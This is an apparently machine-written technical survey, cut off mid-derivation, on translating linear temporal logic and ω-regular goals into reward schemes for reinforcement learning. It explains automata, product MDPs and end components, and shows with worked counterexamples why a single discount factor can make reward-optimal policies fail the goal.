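# Turning LTL and ω-Regular Goals into Rewards for Reinforcement Learning, and When Discounting Breaks Optimality

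## Temporal-logic goals and reward signals: the concepts needed

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment whose workings it does not know, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer has to specify those rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL) gives the designer another way to state a task, as a formula that each endless run of the agent either satisfies or violates. Standard learning algorithms maximise sums or averages of rewards, so using them to learn from a formula requires translating it into rewards. A translation that looks sensible can still favour the wrong behaviour.

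Suppose a cleaning robot should visit its charger again and again and never enter the stairwell. A designer who works with rewards might give a reward of 1 for each visit to the charger and a penalty of 100 for entering the stairwell. A hundred extra visits would then make up for entering the stairwell once. Under the original goal, extra visits add nothing, and entering the stairwell even once is a failure. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to produce the desired event every ten steps with one that produces it at every step but has an even chance of failing altogether. The reliable policy is better if the goal is for the event to keep happening, but if each event earns the same reward, the risky policy gets five times as much reward per step on average.

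*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for starting from logic. People find it more natural to describe the behaviour they want as a whole than to assign a reward to each step. Anyone can check the finished policy against the formula, however the agent learned it. And the learner can have the formula from the start, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring, so an algorithm can exploit the formula's structure. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) adds that an ordinary reward function depends on only one transition at a time, while a task like opening a freezer, taking something out and closing it again takes many. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) and *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*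 (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) both describe designing rewards by hand as tedious and error-prone. However, a designer can also write the wrong formula, and a formula gives no credit to behaviour that nearly satisfies it.

### The environment and what the learner knows

A finite Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀ and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A run is an infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions. A policy maps each finite history to a probability distribution over actions. It is memoryless if this distribution depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action. An MDP and a policy together determine a probability distribution over runs.

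Goals refer to events like "charger" or "stairwell", so the model also needs labels. A labelling function λ assigns to each transition the set of propositions that hold there, so a run produces an infinite sequence of labels. Many papers label states instead, but *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) labels transitions, which is more general because a goal can then mention actions ("reach this state without ever taking that action").

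The running example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The MDP is deterministic and has two states, s₀ (away from the station) and s₁ (at the station). In s₀, action a keeps the car where it is and action b takes it to the station. In s₁, the only action is b, which takes the car back to s₀. The transition from s₀ to s₁ is labelled {p}, for petrol, and the other transitions have the empty label ∅.

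In their learning problem, Alur and colleagues give the learner the states, the actions, the initial state s₀, the labels and a simulator, but not the transition probabilities P. The simulator, which may be the robot itself, has two functions. The function reset() returns to s₀, and step(a) performs action a and returns a next state drawn according to P. The learner can estimate P by counting outcomes, but a transition that never appears in a thousand tries may still be possible, since its probability might be one in a million. After each reset or step, the learning algorithm outputs its current best guess at a policy.

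For a set L of acceptable label sequences, the value of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that the run's label sequence lies in L. The learner's task is to find a policy that maximises this probability.

### Two ways of adding up rewards

A reward function R assigns a number to each transition; write rᵢ for R(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), the reward at step i. Since a run never ends, its plain total may be infinite, and there are two usual ways round that. The discounted sum uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

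E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The limit average uses the reward per step in the long run:

lim inf (as t → ∞) of E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ]

Here E is the expected value over runs under the policy. The definition uses the lower limit, lim inf, because some policies have running averages that never converge. Kazemi and colleagues note that a finite MDP always has optimal memoryless policies whose averages converge, so using lim inf does not affect the best achievable value.

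The discounted sum gives more weight to earlier rewards, while the limit average does not depend on the rewards in any finite part of the run. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from step k onwards and nothing before. The discounted sum is γᵏ/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 is 10 if k = 0 and about 3.49 if k = 10. The limit average is 1 for every k. If the agent instead earns a single reward of 1 at step k, the discounted sum is γᵏ and the limit average is 0.

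### Formulas about infinite sequences

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in the 1970s. An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence w₀w₁w₂… in which each wᵢ is a set of propositions. A proposition p holds if p belongs to w₀. The connectives "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "and" (∧) have their usual meaning, and two operators deal with time:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds of the sequence that starts one position later.
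- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds from some position j, and φ holds from every position before j.

Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice. F φ, "eventually", stands for "true U φ", and G φ, "always", stands for ¬F¬φ.

| Formula | Meaning | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| F p | reachability: p happens at least once | reach the charger |
| G ¬q | safety: q never happens | never enter the stairwell |
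| (¬q) U p | reach p, and avoid q until then | reach the charger without crossing the wet floor |
| G F p | p happens infinitely often | charge again and again |
| F G p | from some point on, p always holds | end up in the docking bay for good |

A sequence that alternates forever between p and not-p satisfies G F p and violates F G p. The robot's full task is (G F charger) ∧ (G ¬stairwell).

A learner sees only finite stretches of behaviour, and the patterns differ in what such a stretch can settle. A violation of a safety goal always shows up after finitely many steps. Reaching the target confirms success for a reachability goal, but no finite observation can confirm failure, because the target might still lie ahead. For G F p, finite observations can confirm neither success nor failure. A robot that has not charged for a million steps may still charge infinitely often, and one that has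 charged a million times may never charge again.

In LTL, the petrol goal is (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), which means that there is no petrol before some step j, there is petrol at step j, and there is none afterwards. The label sequence ∅, ∅, {p}, ∅, ∅, … satisfies it with j = 2. If a second {p} appears later, j = 2 fails because p occurs again after step 2, and every later j fails because p has already occurred.

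An ω-regular language is any set of infinite sequences that a finite automaton of the kinds described next can recognise. Every LTL formula defines one, but LTL cannot express all of them. For example, no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even-numbered step, and odd steps do not matter", although an automaton can check it by using two states to track whether the step number is even.

### Automata that monitor a run

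An automaton on infinite sequences has finitely many states, starts in one of them and moves as it reads each label. It is deterministic if the current state and label determine the next state. Because the input never ends, a run has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states or transitions recur infinitely often.

A deterministic Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of states. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, its run visits Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often. These automata recognise exactly the ω-regular languages. The automaton for the petrol goal has three states that count visits: q₀ for none, q₁ for one, and q₂ for more than one. The label {p} moves it from q₀ to q₁ and from q₁ to q₂, the label ∅ leaves it where it is, and once in q₂ it never leaves. The only pair is ({q₁}, ∅), so the automaton accepts if it reaches q₁ and stays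 there forever.

Büchi automata have a simpler condition. Some transitions are marked as accepting, and a run succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The run doesn't have to avoid any transitions, which makes it convenient to turn acceptance into rewards. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some goals, such as F G p, which requires that p eventually hold forever. Suppose one of them accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy F G p. If it keeps reading p, it must eventually take an accepting transition, because p forever satisfies the goal. If it then reads one label without p and goes back to reading p, it must eventually take another accepting transition for the same reason. Repeating this step forever produces a sequence that the automaton accepts, even though it violates F G p by interrupting p infinitely often.

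A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if some way of choosing among them succeeds. Nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise all ω-regular languages, unlike deterministic ones. In an MDP, though, the agent has to make the automaton's choices as the run unfolds, without seeing the rest of it. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2019) gives a small example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but has to guess the next letter at each move, and a wrong guess makes it reject. If the whole sequence is known in advance, every guess can be correct. If a fair coin produces the letters as the run unfolds, the probability of n correct guesses in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0, even though every sequence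 the coin can produce belongs to the language.

An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every MDP, the best probability of an accepting run, with the agent choosing both its own actions and the automaton's moves, equals the best probability of producing a sequence in the language. Deterministic automata trivially meet this condition because they leave the agent no moves to choose. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) presents the same idea as a game between a player and nature, in which the automaton's free choices must not reduce the player's chance of success.

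Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are also good for MDPs, under mild side conditions that the usual constructions meet. Their states are split into an initial part and a final part. All accepting transitions lie in the final part, which is deterministic and cannot be left. For F G p, the initial part can be a single state that loops on every label and can jump at any step to a final state, which has an accepting loop on p and no other moves. Jumping is a guess that p will hold from then on. The agent needs no foresight to guess correctly, because it can wait to jump until it reaches a region where it can keep p true. Having to choose when to jump still makes learning harder. Hahn and colleagues point out that these automata often have many possible jumps and no way to correct a bad one, and they propose "slim" automata, which are also good for MDPs and have at most two moves per label from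 each state.

Tools build all these automata from formulas. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, derive Rabin, limit-deterministic and nondeterministic Büchi automata from a single theorem. In the worst case, nondeterministic automata grow exponentially with the length of the formula, while Rabin and limit-deterministic automata grow doubly exponentially. No construction can do better asymptotically. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) extends direct translation into limit-deterministic automata to formulas that also refer to the past.

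### The product MDP

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q). Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the automaton's next state on the label λ(s, a, s′), and with probability 0 otherwise. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent's action also chooses the automaton's move. The learner can simulate the product without knowing P by calling step(a), reading the label and updating q itself.

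The petrol station example has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The car cannot reach (s₁, q₀), because arriving at the station moves the automaton out of q₀. The other five behave as follows.

| Product state | Situation | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s₀, q₀) | no visit yet | stay | go to (s₁, q₁) |
| (s₁, q₁) | first visit | unavailable | go to (s₀, q₁) |
| (s₀, q₁) | one visit made | stay | go to (s₁, q₂) |
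| (s₁, q₂) | a visit too many | unavailable | go to (s₀, q₂) |
| (s₀, q₂) | goal lost | stay | go to (s₁, q₂) |

The acceptance condition carries over, so a run succeeds if it visits (s₀, q₁) or (s₁, q₁) infinitely often. The best policy takes b at (s₀, q₀) and, once the car has returned to s₀, always takes a at (s₀, q₁). This policy is memoryless on the product, but every memoryless policy on the original two states has satisfaction probability 0. If the car always chooses a in s₀, it never refuels, and if it chooses b there with any fixed positive probability, it almost surely refuels infinitely often. A policy that remembers whether the visit has taken place succeeds with certainty, and the product stores that information in the state.

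### Where runs settle

An end component is a part of the product where the agent can stay forever and keep moving between all its states. Formally, it is a set T of states, with a non-empty set Act(v) of permitted actions for each v in T, such that no permitted action can lead out of T and every state in T can be reached from every other through permitted actions. The component is accepting if T satisfies the automaton's condition. For a Rabin automaton, this means that, for some pair, T contains a state of Aᵢ and no state of Rᵢ.

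The petrol product has five end components. Three consist of a single state with action a, at (s₀, q₀), (s₀, q₁) and (s₀, q₂). The other two contain (s₀, q₂) and (s₁, q₂); in (s₀, q₂), one allows only action b, and the other allows both a and b. Only the end component at (s₀, q₁) is accepting. The state (s₁, q₁) also satisfies the acceptance condition but belongs to no end component, because the car passes through it once and cannot return.

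Under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often in a run almost surely form an end component. Le and colleagues repeat the standard proof, which goes back to work by Luca de Alfaro in the 1990s. Let T be the set of states that recur infinitely often in a run and, for each state v in T, let Act(v) be the set of actions taken infinitely often at v. There are finitely many possible pairs (T, Act), so it is enough to show that each pair that is not an end component has probability 0.

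1. Suppose some recurring action leads out of T with probability ε > 0. The run takes that action infinitely often, yet from some moment on it never leaves T. The chance of surviving k such attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0.
2. Suppose instead that no recurring action leads out of T. From some moment on the run uses only recurring actions, and it keeps coming back to every state of T. So it travels from each state of T to each other state by permitted actions, and the connection condition holds.

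Rabin acceptance depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often. Almost surely, these are exactly the states of the end component T in which the run settles, so the run meets the goal if and only if T is accepting.

A car that waits at (s₀, q₁) for a thousand steps and then chooses b has not settled in the accepting component. It has left the component and lost. An accepting component can also contain a smaller one that is not accepting. In an example from Le and colleagues, an agent in s₀ may loop there with action b or go to s₁ and back with action a, and the goal is to visit s₁ infinitely often. The two states with all their actions form an accepting end component, but an agent that only ever loops at s₀ settles in a smaller component that is not accepting. Being inside an accepting component therefore makes the goal achievable but does not guarantee that the agent achieves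 it. If the agent picks among the permitted actions at random, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1.

### A graph problem and a reachability problem

Let W be the set of all product states that lie in some accepting end component. The maximum satisfaction probability equals the maximum probability of reaching W. A successful run almost surely settles in an accepting end component, so the probability of success under any policy is at most the probability of reaching W. This bound can be attained because an agent that reaches W can then choose randomly among the actions its component permits and succeed with probability 1.

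Finding W is a graph problem. It depends on which transitions are possible and not on how likely they are. Reaching W is a matter of numbers. The best probability V(v) of getting there from state v is 1 inside W and 0 wherever W is out of reach. Elsewhere it satisfies

V(v) = max over actions a of Σ P(v, a, v′) · V(v′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states v′ (and P now denotes the product's transition probabilities). Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, state the split in a slightly different form, with the set of states from which success is certain in place of W. Known graph algorithms compute that set in less than quadratic time, and they conclude that reachability is the core task for every ω-regular goal.

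A variation on the petrol example shows that a small change in transition probabilities can change the optimal policy, even when the same transitions remain possible. Suppose two roads lead to the station. The highway gets the car there with probability 0.9 and otherwise wrecks it. The back road gets it there with probability 0.8, wrecks it with probability 0.05, and returns it to the start with probability 0.15, free to try again. Once the car has refuelled it can stay at home, so arriving means success. If the car always takes the back road, its probability of success v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.15v, so v ≈ 0.941, which beats the highway. Now suppose the probability of a wreck rises by five percentage points to 0.1 and the probability of a return falls to 0.1. Then v = 0.8 + 0.1v, so v ≈ 0.889, and the highway is better.

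A program that has P can solve both problems exactly. The learner does not have P, so it cannot determine the transition probabilities with certainty, or even the graph unless it is given the set of possible transitions.

### Reward machines

The petrol goal depends on history, so rewards that express it must too. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to define such rewards. A reward machine has a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, an update function δᵤ that changes its state as events happen, and an output function δᵣ that determines the reward for each transition given the machine's current state. It may also have terminal states, which end the task; the designer leaves them out for a task that never ends. Camacho and colleagues describe it as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output with every move.

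Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the reward machine with a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the task ends. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends with no reward. Entering the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without, so no reward function that depends only on the robot's position can express this task.

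Such a reward becomes an ordinary reward function once the machine's state is added to the environment's state. On the pairs (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where u′ is the state to which δᵤ moves the machine, and the reward depends only on s, u, a and s′. A policy earns the same expected discounted reward on this enlarged MDP as it does with the machine, so any standard algorithm can run on the pairs. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q of the value of each action in each state and, after every step, moves it a little towards r + γ · max q′, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

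A reward machine has finite memory, so it can give a reward on the third visit to a room but cannot keep an unlimited count of visits. Definitions differ in what the machine takes as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues use labels to update the machine, while Le and colleagues allow the whole transition as input, including state names. Some impossibility results apply only to machines that take just labels as input.

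An automaton can supply some or all of the memory for an ω-regular goal. For the petrol station, three machine states are enough (no visit, one visit, more than one). The designer must then choose the rewards while P is unknown. Alur and colleagues call the translation optimality-preserving if, for every P, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal.

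## Reward schemes with discount factors, 2014 to 2020

The most direct translation gives the agent a fixed reward each time the automaton makes an accepting move, and discounts all rewards by a single factor γ. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first version in 2014, using deterministic Rabin automata. Their learner works with one Rabin pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) at a time and gets a positive reward for visiting Aᵢ, a penalty for visiting Rᵢ and nothing elsewhere. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, then for a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and γ close enough to 1, every reward-optimal policy does too. From 2018, Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and colleagues instead used limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which need only positive rewards.

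### Why a single discount factor fails

Suppose the goal is G F b, "infinitely often b", and the agent chooses once between two actions. The action *steady* always leads to a loop that shows b at every second step, beginning at once. The action *gamble* leads with probability 0.9 to a loop that shows b at every step, and otherwise to a dead state where b never occurs. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.9, so *steady* is the right choice. With a reward of 1 for each b, the discounted sums from the moment the agent enters the loop are

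steady: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

gamble: 0.9 · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.9/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 these sums are about 50 and 90, so the agent chooses *gamble*. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't change the choice. At γ = 0.999 the sums are about 500 and 900. The second sum divided by the first is 0.9(1 + γ), which rises towards 1.8 as γ approaches 1. Multiplying both rewards by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The agent chooses *steady* only if γ is below 1/9, because rewards after the first b then count for little. If the steady loop showed its first b one step later, the agent would choose *gamble* for every γ.

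*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses a test model with the same numbers as this example. A 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues had already given a counterexample of the same kind. In it, the agent must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. Action a lets it do so with certainty. Action b leads to one green cell with probability p and to another with probability 1 − p. If all accepting transitions earn the same reward, the policy with the highest average reward chooses b whenever p is above 1/2, so it gives up certain success. The discounted sum favours the same policy when γ is close to 1. A deterministic Büchi automaton can express this goal, so Rabin penalties do not cause the failure.

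Rabin automata add another problem because the designer has to pick a pair in advance. In another example from Hahn and colleagues, four cells form a square. The action *rest* keeps the agent where it is, while *go* moves it to the neighbouring cell in the same row with probability p and to the neighbouring cell in the same column with probability 1 − p. The agent must eventually stay forever in one of the two cells next to its starting cell, and must never enter the cell diagonally opposite the start. It is certain to succeed if it chooses *go* once and then always rests.

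The Rabin automaton has one pair for each neighbour. If the reward comes from the row neighbour's pair, resting in the column neighbour earns nothing, so the agent gets more reward by choosing *go* again, even though it risks entering the forbidden cell. Its probability v of reaching the row neighbour satisfies v = p + (1 − p)²v, so v = 1/(2 − p). With the other pair, the corresponding probability is 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2 both equal 2/3, although another policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. This refutes the 2014 claim, since neither pair leads to the right policy.

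### Ending the run at random

In the same 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues proposed a repair in which each accepting transition ends the run with a small probability. They choose a number ζ between 0 and 1 and add a sink state t to the product MDP. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and the probabilities of its original destinations are multiplied by ζ. The agent earns 1 for reaching t and nothing otherwise. The learner can simulate this construction without knowing any transition probabilities. After each accepting transition, it draws a random number, and with probability 1 − ζ it records the reward and starts a new episode.

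A run with k accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart the transitions are. Therefore *steady* has value 1 and *gamble* has value 0.9 for every ζ.

Some error remains, because a run may take a few accepting transitions and then fail. To bound the error, fix a memoryless policy. The end component in which the run settles is then one that it can no longer leave. Call this a closed component, accepting if it contains an accepting transition and rejecting if not. Let a be the policy's satisfaction probability, p(ζ) its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a closed component. Then

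a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

The left inequality holds because every run that would have satisfied the goal almost surely reaches the sink. The excess on the right comes from runs that reach the sink before they enter a closed component. If there are k accepting transitions before that entry, the chance of this is 1 − ζᵏ ≤ k(1 − ζ), and the average of k is f.

A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and at least one of them is optimal. Let δ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best, and let f_max be the largest f for any policy and starting state. A threshold for ζ exists because, when (1 − ζ) · f_max < δ, a suboptimal policy cannot make up the gap, and any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal. If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ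 works, because a policy can reach the sink with probability 1 only if it cannot enter a rejecting component.

In practice, ζ can matter even then. Hahn and colleagues built a model with two chains of states. The losing chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting component, while the winning chain has none until it reaches an accepting component. With small ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains as equally good, and the resulting mixed policy satisfied the goal with probability 0.5. As ζ grew, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the losing chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. If a losing chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, its value is 1 − 0.5²⁰, which is less than a millionth below 1, a difference too small for a learner working from samples to detect.

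The values alone also do not identify a good policy. In a single state with an accepting loop and an idle loop, both actions have value 1 because idling for a while does not reduce the chance of reaching the sink later, but an agent that always idles fails. Mungojerrie, the tool that Hahn and colleagues wrote for their experiments, therefore chooses at random among all actions with the highest value. They tested it on 21 models and confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker, a program that computes them exactly from the known transitions. In 19 of the models, the best probability of meeting the goal was 1, so the experiments provide little evidence about the cases where the theory requires a large ζ.

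### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, let the run continue and changed the discounting. In an accepting state the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and the factor γ_B discounts everything that follows. In any other state it earns nothing, and a factor γ closer to 1 applies. If G is the return from the current state and G′ the return from the next, then

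G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · G′ in an accepting state

G = γ · G′ in any other state

A run consisting only of accepting states has return 1, and a run without any has return 0. In a loop with one accepting state every m steps, the return from the accepting state is

v = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γᵐ⁻¹)

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values, the steady loop (m = 2) has a return of about 0.999, and *gamble* has a return of 0.9. If γ were also 0.99, the steady loop's return would fall to about 0.50 and the agent would again choose *gamble*. For γ_B = 0.99, the agent correctly chooses the steady loop only if γ is above about 0.9989.

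The general condition is that, as γ approaches 1, γ_B also approaches 1 and

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0

So γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does, for example by setting 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)². If the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) instead stayed at some constant c > 0, the loop's return would tend to 1/(1 + (m − 1)c), which still depends on how often the accepting state recurs, although it should not. For c = 1, the limit is 1/m, the frequency of visits to the accepting state.

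Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the expected return of every memoryless policy approaches the probability that the policy satisfies the goal. The proof treats successful and failing runs separately.

1. A successful run almost surely reaches an accepting state of an accepting closed component. Let n be the expected number of non-accepting steps between visits to such a state. Since the average of γᴺ is at least γ to the power of the average of N (Jensen's inequality), the state's value is at least (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γⁿ). This tends to 1 because n(1 − γ) becomes negligible next to 1 − γ_B. Getting there takes some finite expected number m of steps, which costs at most a factor of γᵐ, and this also tends to 1.
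2. A failing run enters a rejecting component after some finite expected number m′ of steps and earns nothing from then on. Even if every state before that were accepting, its expected return would be at most 1 − γ_B to the power m′, which tends to 0 as γ_B approaches 1.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected return that approaches the satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, those that maximize the expected return also maximize the satisfaction probability once γ exceeds some threshold below 1.

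Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated robot that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, the robot had to settle in a safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route had a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a detour that almost surely avoids unsafe cells. In a second task, it had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task has 47 states, and the product MDP has 940. The learned policy followed the required order of visits.

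### Earlier rewards from the same idea

The agent needs 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average to reach the sink, which is 100 for ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 for ζ = 0.9999. It receives no reward until then, so learning needs long episodes. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) addressed the same sparsity of rewards for automata with several accepting sets by rewarding visits to sets that the run has not visited recently.

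In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues derive two schemes with earlier rewards from the sink construction. The total-reward scheme keeps the sink but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it ends the run. A run enters the sink at most once, and each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, so

p(ζ) = (1 − ζ) · (expected number of accepting transitions before the run ends)

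The expected total reward is therefore p(ζ)/(1 − ζ). All policies keep their order, and the threshold for ζ stays the same.

The other scheme drops the sink and gives a reward of ζⁱ for an accepting transition that comes after i earlier ones. With the sink, a run survives i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ, so the expected reward is the same in both schemes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". A reward machine cannot keep track of every power ζⁱ. Instead, the reward can stay at 1 while the learner multiplies its discount factor by ζ at each accepting transition. This requires an algorithm that allows the discount factor to vary between transitions.

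| Scheme | Value of *steady* | Value of *gamble* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 for each b, γ = 0.99 | about 50 | 90 |
| Sink, ζ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two factors, γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | about 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Total reward with sink, ζ = 0.99 | 100 | 90 |
| Discount at accepting transitions, ζ = 0.99 | 100 | 90 |

This also explains why Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors work. If a learner with an ordinary discount factor γ uses the scheme without the sink, the total discount after an accepting transition is ζγ, which corresponds to γ_B. The factor ζ makes the reward agree with the goal, and γ provides the discounting that the learning algorithm needs to converge.

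The two denser schemes have the same expected return but very different variance. In the steady loop with ζ = 0.99, the total reward before the sink varies because the length of the run is random, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 99.5. Without the sink, the discounted sum is always exactly 100.

Hahn and colleagues compared these schemes with the plain reward of 1 per accepting transition, using 207,900 runs of Q-learning on 11 models. The sink scheme and the discounted scheme performed about equally well overall, but on the hardest model the discounted scheme took 4 seconds and the sink scheme took more than 40. The total-reward scheme worked poorly with Q-learning, and its value estimates were up to 3.5 times too high. The plain scheme was the slowest on 10 of the 11 models.

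Even so, the plain scheme found the right policy on the model behind the *steady* and *gamble* example, where maximising its reward gives the wrong one. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the agent behaved correctly because Q-learning had not converged to the policy that maximises the reward. They also note that a constant discount factor, as in the work of Hasanbeig and colleagues, usually gives good results in practice. Ten of their 11 models have a policy that succeeds with certainty, so this evidence comes mostly from the easier case.

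### What happens when one factor equals 1

With γ = 1, non-accepting steps are not discounted, and every accepting loop has value exactly 1, however rarely b occurs in it. Several later schemes, including eventual discounting, set γ = 1. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can mislead the learner. Learning algorithms find values by solving the Bellman equation, which sets each state's value equal to its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With γ = 1, this equation can have many solutions.

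The example has three states. From s₁, action α leads to s₂, an accepting state with a self-loop, and action β leads to s₃, a non-accepting state with a self-loop. The Bellman equation for s₂ is V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · V(s₂), so V(s₂) = 1. For s₃ it is V(s₃) = V(s₃), which any number satisfies. The true value of s₃ is 0, but a learner that converges to V(s₃) = 2 will choose β and is certain to fail.

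For a fixed policy, Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the only solution if γ < 1. If γ = 1, they are the only solution that assigns 0 to every state in a rejecting closed component. A learner that does not know the graph cannot tell which states those are, but it can start all its estimates at 0. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that this is enough when the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed. Repeated Bellman updates leave the rejecting components at 0, and elsewhere the discount at accepting states gradually spreads to the states that lead there. After k updates, the largest error is at most

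(1 − (1 − γ_B) · εⁿ)^⌊k/(n+1)⌋

times the largest true value, where ε is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities and n is the number of non-accepting states outside rejecting components. The guarantee can be weak. With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n = 3, the bound halves only once every 280,000 updates or so, although actual convergence may be much faster.

A learner that works from samples and chooses its own actions can go wrong even if its estimates start at 0. Hahn and colleagues give an example with the sink scheme, ζ = 1/2, γ = 1 and a learning rate of 1/2. In the starting state, action b idles, while action a may lead to the sink or to a dead end. If a reaches the sink n times in a row by chance, its estimate rises from 0 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Each idle step then moves the estimate for b halfway towards the higher of the two estimates, so after m idle steps it is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)(1 − 2⁻ⁿ).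 Later bad outcomes can lower the estimate for a but not the estimate for b, because each update to b's estimate replaces it with an average of itself and a number at least as large. The estimate for b can therefore stay close to 1 even though the true value of the state is below 3/4, and the agent may then idle forever.

Any γ below 1 corrects this in the long run, since every idle step then shrinks an inflated estimate slightly. Q-learning converges for γ < 1 under standard conditions on the learning rate, and for γ close enough to 1 the resulting policy also maximises the undiscounted reward. However, the known bound on "close enough" is extreme. For n states and transition probabilities that are fractions with numerators and denominators up to M, Hahn and colleagues cite the bound

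1 − 1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²))

For three states and M = 10, this differs from 1 by about 5 × 10⁻²³, too little for standard floating-point numbers to represent. The experiments used γ = 0.99999, and lower values gave similar results.

### The leaking loop

All the repairs share the difficulty that the safe value of ζ or γ_B depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose the agent can choose between two actions. The first enters a loop that shows b at every step but moves to a dead state with probability 0.001 each time, so the run almost surely ends in the dead state and the satisfaction probability is 0. The second leads with probability 0.5 to a loop that shows b forever, and otherwise to the dead state. Its satisfaction probability is 0.5, so it is the right choice.

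Under the sink scheme, write ℓ for the leak probability. The leaking loop's value p satisfies p = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − ℓ)p, so

p = (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζℓ)

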